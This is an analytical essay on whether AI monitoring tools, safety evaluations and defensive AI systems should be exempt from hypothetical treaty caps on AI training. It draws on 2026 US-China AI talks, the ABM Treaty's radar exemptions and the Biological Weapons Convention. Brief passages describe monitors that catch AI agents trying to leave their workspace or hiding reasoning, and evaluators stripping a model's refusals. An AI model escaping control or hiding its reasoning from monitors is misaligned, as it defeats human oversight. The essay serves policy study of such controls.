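# Whether AI safety monitoring and defensive tools fall under arms-control limits

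## The question, the tools it concerns and where negotiations stand

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build, keep or use. Many such limits raise the question of how to treat equipment that uses the restricted technology to detect cheating or protect people. States have faced this question over missile defence, biological research and inspectors' instruments. They would face it again if they agreed to limit artificial intelligence, because many of the tools for monitoring, testing and resisting AI systems are also AI systems.

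Suppose a treaty bars its parties from training any AI model using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations (an invented figure). One government asks permission to train a model three times that size to search satellite images, electricity records and chip shipments for signs of secret training elsewhere. It argues that a model under the cap would miss too much. Another government makes the same request so that it can find and patch flaws in its power grid's software before an attacker finds them.

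Refusing the requests makes the treaty harder to police and leaves the grid open to attack by anyone who trains a model in secret or already owned a strong one when the cap took effect. Granting them gives each government a model three times over the cap, and nothing in the model restricts it to satellite images or grid software. Which choice is worse depends largely on whether the job really needs a model above the cap and whether outsiders can tell that the model is still doing that job a year later.

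### Basic terms

Verification means checking whether the other parties are complying with an agreement. States do some of this without permission, using their own satellites and radars, which arms-control texts call national technical means. Other checks, such as inspections inside a plant, need consent. If the plant holds secrets, the parties may agree on an information barrier, a device or procedure that gives inspectors an agreed answer, such as yes or no, without revealing the data behind it.

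Something is dual-use if it has both harmful and harmless uses, or both offensive and defensive ones. Dual-use equipment worries negotiators mainly because of breakout, in which a state moves rapidly from permitted activity to a prohibited capability before others can respond. A state with a large lawful stock of such equipment is closer to that capability than a state that starts from nothing.

For AI, the distance depends on how models are made. Training creates or changes a model and produces its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Inference means running the finished model. Training and inference both use computation, which engineers count in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The cap in the example is therefore $10^{26}$ FLOP.

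Analysts often count mixed stocks of AI chips in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, which performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second at its peak. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak performs $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per second. It would reach the cap in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and would need about 87 days for the oversized monitor. An inspector who knew the number of chips, what share of peak they ran at and for how long could estimate the total, but could not tell from it what the model was for.

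Breakout could then be quick, because a government that holds weights above the cap for a permitted purpose can misuse them without new chips or a second 87-day training run. It can give the model different instructions or briefly retrain it on other material.

### Monitoring tools, safety evaluations and defensive systems

People who ask for an exemption (a provision that leaves some use, quantity or facility outside a limit) tend to speak of "safety" or "defensive" AI in general. But these labels cover systems with different needs, and a concession that suits one can be useless or dangerous for another.

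A monitoring tool watches other AI systems, data centres or treaty-relevant activity and reports what it finds. It might read everything a company's AI agents write and flag attempts to leave their permitted workspace, or it might compare a data centre's power draw with its declared workload. It mostly needs chips to run inference continuously, in proportion to the traffic it watches. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it processes. A monitor one-tenth the size of the system it watches, reading each token once, therefore adds roughly a tenth to the computation required. A cap on chips would restrict this use, but a cap on training would matter only if small monitors prove too weak. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between power records and the reasoning of a model that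 tries to hide something. The monitor also needs access to the other party's logs or traffic, which may be the data that party most wants to protect. It needs little offensive skill beyond knowing how cheaters hide.

A safety evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. When someone other than the developer runs it, it is an audit. What an evaluator can learn depends mostly on access. An evaluator who can only type questions into the public version learns what that version will do. To learn what the model could do for someone who had stolen the weights, the evaluator needs a version without its refusals, and may want to retrain it to bring out its most harmful abilities. This temporarily creates a more dangerous model than the developer meant to release. Evaluators also need some offensive skill, because testing whether a model can break into a network requires a realistic network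 and a person who can recognise a real break-in. Evaluations usually need far fewer chips than training. A treaty that forbids models above some level of *capability* cannot rely on tests of finished models alone, because by the time an evaluator finds the forbidden capability, someone has already trained the model.

Defensive systems stop attacks or repair the damage. They include interceptors that shoot down missiles and AI models that find and fix software flaws. Most of the work these models do is the same as an attacker's, because they must locate a flaw and usually show that it could be exploited before they can patch it. They therefore need offensive skill more than the other tools do. Their owners also have the best argument for large training runs, since a defender with a weaker model than the attacker's may miss flaws that the attacker finds. Access is easier to arrange, because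 a government patching its own grid can work on its own code.

These categories overlap. A model that looks for intruders inside a data centre is both monitoring and defending, and an evaluator may also use a flaw-finding model as an opponent in tests. A treaty that gave the categories different privileges would need rules for such cases.

### Four ways to treat them

Negotiators have four broad options for such tools, here applied to the government that wants the oversized monitor.

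| Treatment | Rule | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | The limit does not apply to the tool at all | The government trains the model and owes nobody an account |
| Capped and declared exemption | The tool may exceed the limit, but only up to a fixed number or size, and its owner must declare it | The government may train one model, up to a second and higher ceiling, after declaring the site, the chips and the purpose |
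| Joint control | The parties, or a body they set up, build and run the tool together | A common team trains the model, and no government holds the weights alone |
| No exemption | The limit applies whatever the purpose | The government makes do with a model under the cap |

Under a full exemption, owners could call any oversized model a "monitor" if the other parties cannot check its purpose. Under a capped and declared exemption, some owners may still lie, but the second ceiling limits how much they gain from a breakout, and inspectors can compare the declaration with what they see. This works only if the ceiling is low enough that an owner who cheats with one permitted model cannot cause a disaster.

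Joint control addresses breakout more directly, but it requires rivals to share an AI system. It seems better suited to monitoring, where everyone has an interest in the same findings, than to defence, because few governments would let a rival help run a model that lists the vulnerabilities in their own power grid. The parties would also need to settle who may switch the tool off and what happens to the model's weights if they fall out.

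Inspectors have the easiest job if there is no exemption, because they only have to count the FLOP and can ignore its purpose. The drawback is losing whatever a larger tool would have caught or prevented, which nobody can measure beforehand. A treaty could also treat each kind of tool differently, for example by putting large monitors under joint control, allowing evaluations under a capped and declared exemption, and giving defensive systems no exemption.

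### What governments had agreed by late 2026

No government has yet had to make this choice for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. As of December 2026, no international agreement capped what these models could do, though several draft treaties and other proposals would have. The United States and China had agreed to talk, to warn each other and, according to one side, to keep people in charge of certain military decisions.

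The talks grew out of trade diplomacy. US and Chinese economic teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. According to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, they named Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead a new AI dialogue. When President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, the two governments announced the dialogue, which covers the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two results as the White House, which prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI. The governments differ on when the dialogue began. The Chinese ministry counts a first session in September, while Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global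 governance* cites the US administration as placing the first talks in November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round.

The channel has no public definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent has said the dialogue could cover AI agents that escape control and non-state groups gaining cyber or biological weapons capabilities. Even with a definition, the channel would carry only what a government has noticed and chooses to pass on, and it gives neither side a monitoring tool inside the other's data centres.

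In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. That puts safety evaluations on the agenda in a limited form. Comparing testing methods falls short of an audit, since governments can do it without giving each other access to any model.

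Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI development and include no means of enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to make themselves less opaque and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. That seems right, and it explains why exemptions have not come up, since there are no limits to be exempt from.

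The understanding that Xi and President Donald Trump reached in Shenzhen on 19 November comes closer to a restriction, but it concerns who decides rather than how capable a system may be. Bessent told CNBC the next day that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, as he had in September, but does not mention a military agreement. The two countries had made a narrower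 promise in 2024, when they affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent's sentence contains two rules with different consequences for defensive systems. If people must take part in *any* military decision an AI system makes, an interceptor that fires by itself because no operator could react in time breaks the rule. If the ban covers only *major* military actions, the interceptor is probably allowed. Diplomats in Geneva have argued over similar distinctions in talks on autonomous weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the meeting that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Neither has described a way to check compliance. Checking would be hard, since a weapon with a human in the loop can look the same from outside as one without.

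In the United States, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each firm, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) and *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (Forbes, September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It does not cap capabilities, and its auditors answer to an arrangement between the companies and their own government, so they give foreign states no means of verification.

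Whether any of this leads to limits is uncertain, not least because Trump has made conflicting statements. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes him as saying before the September summit that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", referring to super intelligence, and in Shenzhen he rejected any "globalist regulation" of it. But he also said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At a press conference on 20 November, he spoke both of joint safeguards and of a race in which whoever wins super intelligence wins. Cui Fan, a trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), reads this as an attempt to manage the risks jointly while Washington keeps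 its technological advantage.

The chip rules fit that reading. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. These rules limit capability in a sense, but one country imposes them on another, and they do not restrict its own training. The Straits Times reported Bessent as saying that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks. A government that argues this way counts its most capable models as defensive systems, so a full exemption for defence would cover the models that a cap is meant to limit.

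## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: limits on defences, exemptions for warning radars

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty with missile defence in 1972. Either government could call an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which shoots down incoming nuclear warheads, purely protective. They still agreed to do almost entirely without such systems, and their treaty lasted thirty years. It exempted some monitoring equipment, and the Soviet Union later claimed this exemption for a radar that violated the treaty.

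### Why a shield can provoke more missiles

Each superpower relied on deterrence. Neither would attack first if it expected enough of the other's warheads to survive and destroy it in return. A hypothetical example shows how interceptors undermine this. Suppose countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by A would destroy 900 of B's on the ground. B fires the remaining 100. Each of A's interceptors has a 70 per cent chance of stopping its target.

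| A's interceptors | Warheads that land if A struck first (B fires 100) | Warheads that land if B strikes first (B fires 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 30 | 930 |
| 200 | 9 | 860 |

If A launches a surprise attack and B retaliates with 100 warheads, A can fire two of its 200 interceptors at each one. A warhead then has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent chance of getting past both, so the interceptors stop 91 per cent of the retaliation. If B instead launches a surprise attack with its full force, the same interceptors can engage only one warhead in five, and they stop 140, or 14 per cent of the attack. Whatever A's leaders intend, B's planners will conclude that the interceptors help A mainly if A starts the war.

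B can respond by building more missiles. To land 100 warheads again, it needs 240 to survive A's first strike, because the interceptors would stop 140. If one in ten survives, B needs 2,400 in total. A's 200 interceptors would then have led B to build 1,400 more warheads, and A will want more warheads of its own to keep threatening B's. B could instead put more missiles on submarines, where they are harder to destroy, or plan to fire as soon as its radars detect an attack. The last option is very dangerous because radars can give false alarms.

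Real forces were fairly close to the example. The physicist Michael Lewis, in the Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* (1985), estimated that if the Soviet Union lost all its land-based missiles, its arsenal could fall from about 8,000 warheads to as few as 150 to 250, plus up to 300 more if much of the bomber fleet escaped. A few hundred good interceptors would have mattered a great deal against a force that size.

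An obvious objection is that no sane leader would start a nuclear war expecting "only" nine warheads to land on his cities. That seems right about leaders in a crisis. But military planners order weapons years ahead and prepare for the worst case, so the arms race can follow even if nobody ever contemplates the attack. Supporters of missile defence had another objection, that a government should protect its people rather than promise to avenge them. A good enough shield would do so, but in the example it would need thousands of interceptors, and while A was building them it would pass through the stage at which they chiefly help an attacker. (Some proposals for AI rely on a related kind of deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.)

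### What the two governments agreed in 1972

In the preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the parties reasoned that limits on defences would help to curb "the race in strategic offensive arms". Under Article I, they agreed not to deploy a defence of their whole territory or provide a "base for such a defense". In its letter submitting the treaty to President Nixon, the State Department (1972) explained that the ban on a "base" also covered radars deployed for other purposes if they could support a nationwide system.

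Article III, the main exemption, let each country defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missile silos. Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometres and hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. An agreed statement kept the centres of the two areas at least 1,300 kilometres apart so they could not merge into a regional shield. The capital's ABM radars had to fit inside six complexes, each at most three kilometres across. The missile field could have two large radars and eighteen smaller ones.

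These limits followed what the parties had already built. According to the State Department, the Soviet Union could keep its system around Moscow and the United States could keep the one it was building near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but the United States had to abandon a complex it had started in Montana. Two years later, the *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1974) halved the allowance. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow site and the United States kept Grand Forks, which Congress soon phased out, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*.

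The exemption was capped at a hundred interceptors in one known place, which could not protect a country from thousands of warheads. Defending silos was also the least provocative use for them, because it let more warheads survive a first strike while leaving cities as exposed as before.

Article IV exempted development and testing but again capped the number of launchers, this time at fifteen, all at agreed test ranges. Under Article V the parties gave up sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems, along with launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly. All of these would have made a breakout easier. Mobile launchers are harder to count by satellite than fixed ones because they move, and a launcher that reloads in minutes can do the work of several that do not.

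Article VI covered equipment that was not officially ABM equipment. The parties promised not to give such missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, and not to test them "in an ABM mode". The American delegation explained how it understood that phrase in a statement reproduced in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). An air-defence missile would count as tested in an ABM mode if, for example, its owner fired it at a target with the flight path of a strategic missile. A radar would count if it took measurements on such a target during re-entry. The delegation excluded radars used for range safety or instrumentation. These criteria were practical because the other side could often observe a test but could not observe an untested ability.

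The parties treated early-warning radars differently, under Article VI(b). These radars help deterrence by detecting an attack early enough for a government to respond. But a large one may also be able to do the job of a battle-management radar, which tracks individual warheads and directs interceptors towards them. The parties set no limit on the number of early-warning radars, but agreed to place any new ones along the edge of their own territory and point them outward. The State Department's reason for the rule was that a radar on the coast facing the sea can report incoming warheads, but is poorly placed to follow them down to targets far behind it.

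Even a properly placed warning radar could cause suspicion. In 1970 the American delegation warned that the Soviet "Hen House" early-warning radars had "significant ABM potential", and that the United States would object if the Soviet Union put more anti-aircraft missiles around them. Guarding a radar heavily suggests that its owner expects to use it during a war.

The parties were to verify compliance by national technical means, and each promised not to interfere with the other's. They also set up a Standing Consultative Commission for complaints. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty* (2017) notes that the commission could discuss a suspected violation but not punish one.

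### Agreed Statement F: a limit on hardware, an exemption by purpose

None of these articles covered a very large radar that its owner described as something other than an ABM or early-warning radar. The delegations addressed that case in a separate understanding, Agreed Statement F, which applied to phased-array radars. These radars steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish, so they can follow many objects at once.

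The statement measured a radar by its "potential", the mean emitted power in watts multiplied by the antenna area in square metres. More power makes the echo from a distant warhead stronger, and a larger antenna collects more of it, so the product roughly indicates how well a radar can search at long range. The parties agreed not to deploy phased-array radars with a potential above three million. A radar with a 100-square-metre antenna and a mean power of 30 kilowatts is exactly at the limit.

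The limit of three million was the potential that the parties assigned to the Missile Site Radar, the smaller of the two large radars then under construction at Grand Forks. An ordinary radar could therefore be no stronger than one designed for missile defence. The State Department explained that radars above a certain potential would have "an inherent capacity for ABM use" even if their owners deployed them for air defence or air traffic control. So far this is a limit on capability regardless of purpose, like the cap on training in the earlier example.

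But the parties exempted some radars from the limit of three million. The exemption covered radars allowed under Articles III, IV and VI, which were those at the ABM sites and test ranges and the outward-facing warning radars. A party could also deploy a radar of any size to track objects in space or to serve as its national technical means of checking the other side's compliance, although it could not deploy the same hardware for air traffic control.

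This was more generous than the rule for early-warning radars. Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, acknowledged that the treaty allowed large radars for these two purposes "without regard to location or orientation". Statement F also set no limit on their number and no procedure for declaring them. This full exemption depended on a radar's purpose, which only its owner could know for certain.

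There was a good reason to exempt verification: the treaty provided for no inspections, so each side depended on its own equipment to catch the other cheating, and a strict limit would have restricted some of that equipment. But the exemption also carried a risk. Large radars were the slowest part of a nationwide defence to build, and a country that had already built them under the exemption would need only the interceptors. In *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue* (July 1988), Colin Powell sent Reagan a staff paper recording that the government's experts agreed the ban on illegal large radars was essential, because building them takes years and so gives warning of a nationwide defence.

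### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a large building under construction at Abalakovo, near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. CIA photo analysts identified it as the fifth Soviet radar of a new phased-array type and assessed that, like the others, it was an early-warning radar. From the pace of work at similar sites, they estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier.

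An early-warning radar could not lawfully stand there. The site was more than 465 miles (about 750 kilometres) from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and the antenna faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. If so, Statement F exempted it regardless of its position.

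Some American commentators took the defence seriously. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) conceded that the radar looked like other Soviet early-warning radars, but argued that there was no technical violation as long as it was not working as one. This reading of Statement F is hard to fault, but it shows how awkward the exemption was. The United States would have had to wait until the radar was switched on to establish a violation, and by then it would have lost most of the warning that the limit was meant to provide.

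In a February 1985 message to Congress, the US government found a violation in the radar's "siting, orientation and capability" (Reagan Library, 1985). Reagan's 1987 report added that the radar covered the one remaining gap in the Soviet network for detecting and tracking missiles, and said the administration had conclusive evidence that this was its main purpose. Lewis was much more sympathetic to Soviet fears, but his Christian Science Monitor article also described the orientation as ideal for filling the gap and "not very useful for tracking satellites". Although Statement F made location and orientation legally irrelevant for a space-tracking radar, they were the best evidence that this radar was not one. Inferring the radar's purpose this way depended on its antenna facing a fixed direction, and an AI model has no such outward feature.

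Soviet officials agreed in private. Vitaly Katayev (1986), of the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote in a December 1986 note that building the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because the antenna faced inward to cover the threat from the north-east.

Michael Krepon, an arms-control specialist, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that the Soviet Union chose the site because building inland was much easier. He draws on a book by two former Soviet experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. A lawful site covering the north-east, such as Noril'sk, had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. Soviet officials could also use space tracking as a cover story that was "not entirely false". The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff settled the internal argument largely on cost. The CIA had reached much the same conclusion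 in a secret report of June 1986, according to Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*.

Others in Washington suspected a more serious violation, that the radar was part of a missile defence. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, described such radars as the foundation of any territorial defence, while CIA officials spoke of early warning, as the New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported. In 1988 twenty senators wrote to Reagan that the inland site reduced Soviet warning time by at least six minutes and lay near important missile bases, which suggested to them that the radar was for battle management. The later Soviet accounts support the CIA's view. The radar's location showed that its declared purpose was false, but was much weaker evidence of which forbidden purpose it actually had.

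After 1986 the Soviet government made several offers that would have left at least part of the radar standing. Gorbachev suggested that an international staff run it, according to Krepon's Arms Control Wonk post. Moscow transferred it to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1988 the diplomat Viktor Karpov offered to remove everything except its space-tracking functions, according to the *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States. These offers might have reassured a government worried only about how the radar was being used at the time, but the United States insisted on demolition. This was reasonable given the treaty's logic. A country can send an international staff home or reinstall electronics much faster than it can build a new radar, so the offers would not have given the United States back its years of warning.

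The Soviet Union also complained about American radars. In November 1987 six senior officials pointed out, in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, that the United States had put a new phased-array radar into service at Thule in Greenland and was building another at Fylingdales in Britain, both outside American territory. The United States answered that it was modernising existing radars, and Article VI(b) did apply only to future deployments. But the State Department had written in 1972 that the article prohibited new early-warning radars in third countries, so the American position depended on treating a new phased-array radar as an improvement to the old one. The officials suggested trading the two disputes against each other or, as a last resort, dismantling the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both countries agreed not to withdraw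 from the treaty for ten years.

Moscow got neither deal. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament on 23 October 1989 that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He added that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth about it. Hoffman calls this claim dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 document. Demolition began the following spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

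The radar never went into operation, so the treaty gave the warning its negotiators had wanted. But more than six years passed between the first photograph and the Soviet admission, even though the building was tens of metres high and of a type the CIA already knew. Most of the delay was diplomatic. The evidence was good enough for an American finding within two years, but the Soviet government used the space-tracking exemption to defend the radar for another four.

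### Lasers, and a line drawn by speed

During the radar dispute, the two governments also disagreed about weapons that did not yet exist. In 1983 Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences that included lasers and other weapons in space. Gorbachev said it would inevitably destroy the treaty (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Whether the programme would breach the treaty depended on whether the 1972 limits covered technology invented later.

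The negotiators had tried to settle how the treaty would apply to new technologies. Article II defined an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", "currently" consisting of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In Agreed Statement D, the parties promised to discuss specific limits if anyone created systems "based on other physical principles" that could replace those components.

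On the traditional reading, the three components listed after "currently" are only examples. A laser that shoots down warheads is an ABM system because of what it does, so Article V prohibits developing or testing one in space, and Statement D only provides for talks if the parties ever want to allow some such systems. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broader reading, under which the list of components is complete. Article V would then cover only 1972 technology, and Statement D would be the only provision on anything newer. Supporters could ask why the negotiators had needed Statement D if the treaty already covered future systems. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* went further and argued that the treaty did not specifically prohibit even deploying defences based on newer technology.

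The Heritage argument is hard to reconcile with the State Department letter of 1972, which Nixon sent to the Senate with the treaty. The department wrote that the treaty "would not permit the deployment of such a system", citing the functional definition and the word "currently". The letter also describes Article V as limiting development and testing to fixed, land-based systems, with no exception for new technologies. The traditional reading therefore seems better. The Reagan administration itself promised to keep its programme within that reading for the time being, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

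In the 1990s the difficulty was a more ordinary technology, theatre defences, which protect troops or allies from shorter-range missiles. The treaty limited only defences against strategic missiles. But a good theatre interceptor may have some ability against a strategic warhead, and Article VI(a) prohibited giving it any. On 26 September 1997, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed agreements in New York on the boundary between theatre and strategic defences. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Agreements on ABM & START Treaties* (1997) reproduces them.

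The parties used speed as the main test for separating theatre defences from the strategic defences that the treaty limited. Theatre interceptors that flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second were allowed, provided that nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The same target limits applied to faster interceptors, but the parties did not agree in advance that these interceptors were lawful, and each government would judge its own. Warheads from intercontinental missiles arrive at around 7 kilometres per second, so the permitted test targets were slower than the warheads that theatre interceptors were forbidden to counter.

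Speed is a sensible criterion because other countries' radars can measure it during a test. The weakness is that the limit depended on what an owner had demonstrated. An interceptor that works against a target at 5 kilometres per second might also hit some at 7, and its owner could discover this in a war without ever having broken the test rule. The agreements never came into force because Clinton did not submit them to the Senate.

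### The withdrawal of 2002

President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later, as Article XV allowed. In *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Acton (2021) sets out Bush's reasons before arguing against them. Bush held that the hostility between Washington and Moscow had ended with the Soviet Union, and that the new dangers came from terrorists and "rogue states", against which the treaty prevented the United States from developing effective defences. The theory behind the 1972 treaty does not obviously apply to such opponents. For example, if North Korea has a handful of missiles, few Americans will mind weakening its ability to retaliate.

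Acton replies that engineering was the obstacle. By 2021 the American homeland missile defence system had succeeded in 11 of 19 tests, none of which had involved several incoming missiles at once or a target as fast as a North Korean missile aimed at the lower 48 states. He also argues that withdrawing from the treaty was unnecessary, because it allowed 100 interceptors around silos in North Dakota and the United States had deployed only 44, in Alaska and California.

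The second argument is weaker than it looks. Article III allowed 100 interceptors at Grand Forks, but Article I prohibited a defence of the whole national territory, which was what Bush wanted. A system in North Dakota designed to protect Hawaii as well as the local silos would have needed at least an amendment. Negotiating one with Russia might have been wiser than leaving the treaty, but the treaty as it stood was an obstacle to his plan.

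Acton mainly criticises the withdrawal for fuelling an arms race. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented an intercontinental hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo as answers to the end of the treaty. China has put multiple warheads on some of its missiles and in 2021 tested a glider launched from orbit. American policy is to deter Russia and China by threatening retaliation and to use the interceptors only against smaller threats, but both countries fear what a later American system might do.

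The evidence for this is mixed. Putin had an obvious interest in blaming Washington. Acton notes that Russia first tested the glider in about 2004, two years after the withdrawal took effect, and regards this as support for Putin's account. But two years is a short time to develop such a weapon, so some of the work probably came earlier. American and Russian strategic arsenals also shrank for years after 2002, under treaties signed that year and in 2010, contrary to the simplest version of the theory. China fits the theory better. At the test success rate, 44 interceptors fired one per warhead would stop about 25 warheads, a tiny fraction of Russia's forces, but China had only about twenty missiles able to reach the continental United States when Bush gave notice.

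## Protective and peaceful exemptions in the biological, chemical and nuclear treaties

The ABM Treaty exempted a fixed number of interceptors at known sites and any number of large radars used to track objects in space or check compliance. Both kinds of exemption appear in other weapons treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) exempts protective work based on its purpose alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC) exempts it up to a limit of one tonne per country. Governments first exempted peaceful nuclear explosions, then regulated them, and eventually wrote a test ban without the exemption.

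### Biological weapons: an exemption by purpose alone

People who defend a country against germ weapons have to work with germs. A vaccine developer needs anthrax bacteria to test whether the vaccine stops them, and a detector maker needs samples to test the detector. The drafters of the BWC therefore allowed defensive work with them. Article I, which NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit) reproduces, forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, as vaccination does.

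The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains that the ban is not absolute, so the same flask of anthrax can be lawful in one laboratory and illegal in another. A few millilitres for vaccine trials on animals are clearly justified, while a thousand litres in a country with no vaccine programme are not. For quantities in between, a government has to argue its case, because the convention sets no numerical limit for any agent.

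The purpose test has aged well in one respect. It covers organisms that nobody could make in 1972, including viruses that scientists design with AI, and the parties have never had to update a list. A numerical cap would also have achieved little, since bacteria multiply. A laboratory with one lawful vial can soon grow as much as its equipment will hold, so a limit on the stock would hardly slow a breakout. (The same goes for copies of an AI model.)

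A government that doubts another's justification has few ways to check it. Under Article VI of the biological convention, it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The chemical convention has an organisation of about 500 people to implement it, while the biological convention has a small office that arranges meetings and collects paperwork. In 2022 the parties agreed to enlarge this office, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, from three people to four, according to the unit's own background paper (2025).

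The Soviet Union took advantage of this almost at once. In the 1970s it hid much of a huge weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to open laboratories to one another, but the visits ended within a few years without reaching Russia's military sites. The main problem was that other governments could not find out what quantities the Soviet Union had. The vagueness of Article I mattered less, because nobody could have justified those quantities as protective.

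Since 1987 the parties have exchanged annual reports on their biological activities. The forms cover research centres, national biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, past offensive and defensive work, and vaccine plants. Participation is rising from a low level. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), from the analyst Richard Guthrie's series on the Geneva meetings, records 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024, or about 60 per cent of the parties. By 12 September 2025, 108 of 189 parties had reported for that year. The number that had never sent a report fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, according to a briefing by the support unit's chief, transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

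Governments make little use of the reports, according to the same briefing. When the unit polled around 60 officials who handle the convention for their governments, 59 per cent said they never or hardly ever looked at other countries' reports, and only 7 per cent said they looked regularly. The sample came from one workshop and may not be representative, but people who attend such workshops are probably more interested than average. About 65 per cent of the reports submitted in 2025 by the time of the briefing were open only to other parties. The chief also told delegates that the reports were not designed to assess compliance. *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024) also raises doubts about whether they are complete and accurate.

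An annual report can still help if someone later discovers a laboratory that its owner left out, because the omission is itself suspicious. Journalists discovered such a laboratory in the United States in September 2001.

### The lost protocol and the secret American projects

The parties had been trying since 1995 to negotiate a supplementary treaty, or protocol, to make the BWC easier to enforce. The chairman's 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have visited some declared sites at random and investigated suspected violations. More than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part accepted the draft as the basis for a final decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*.

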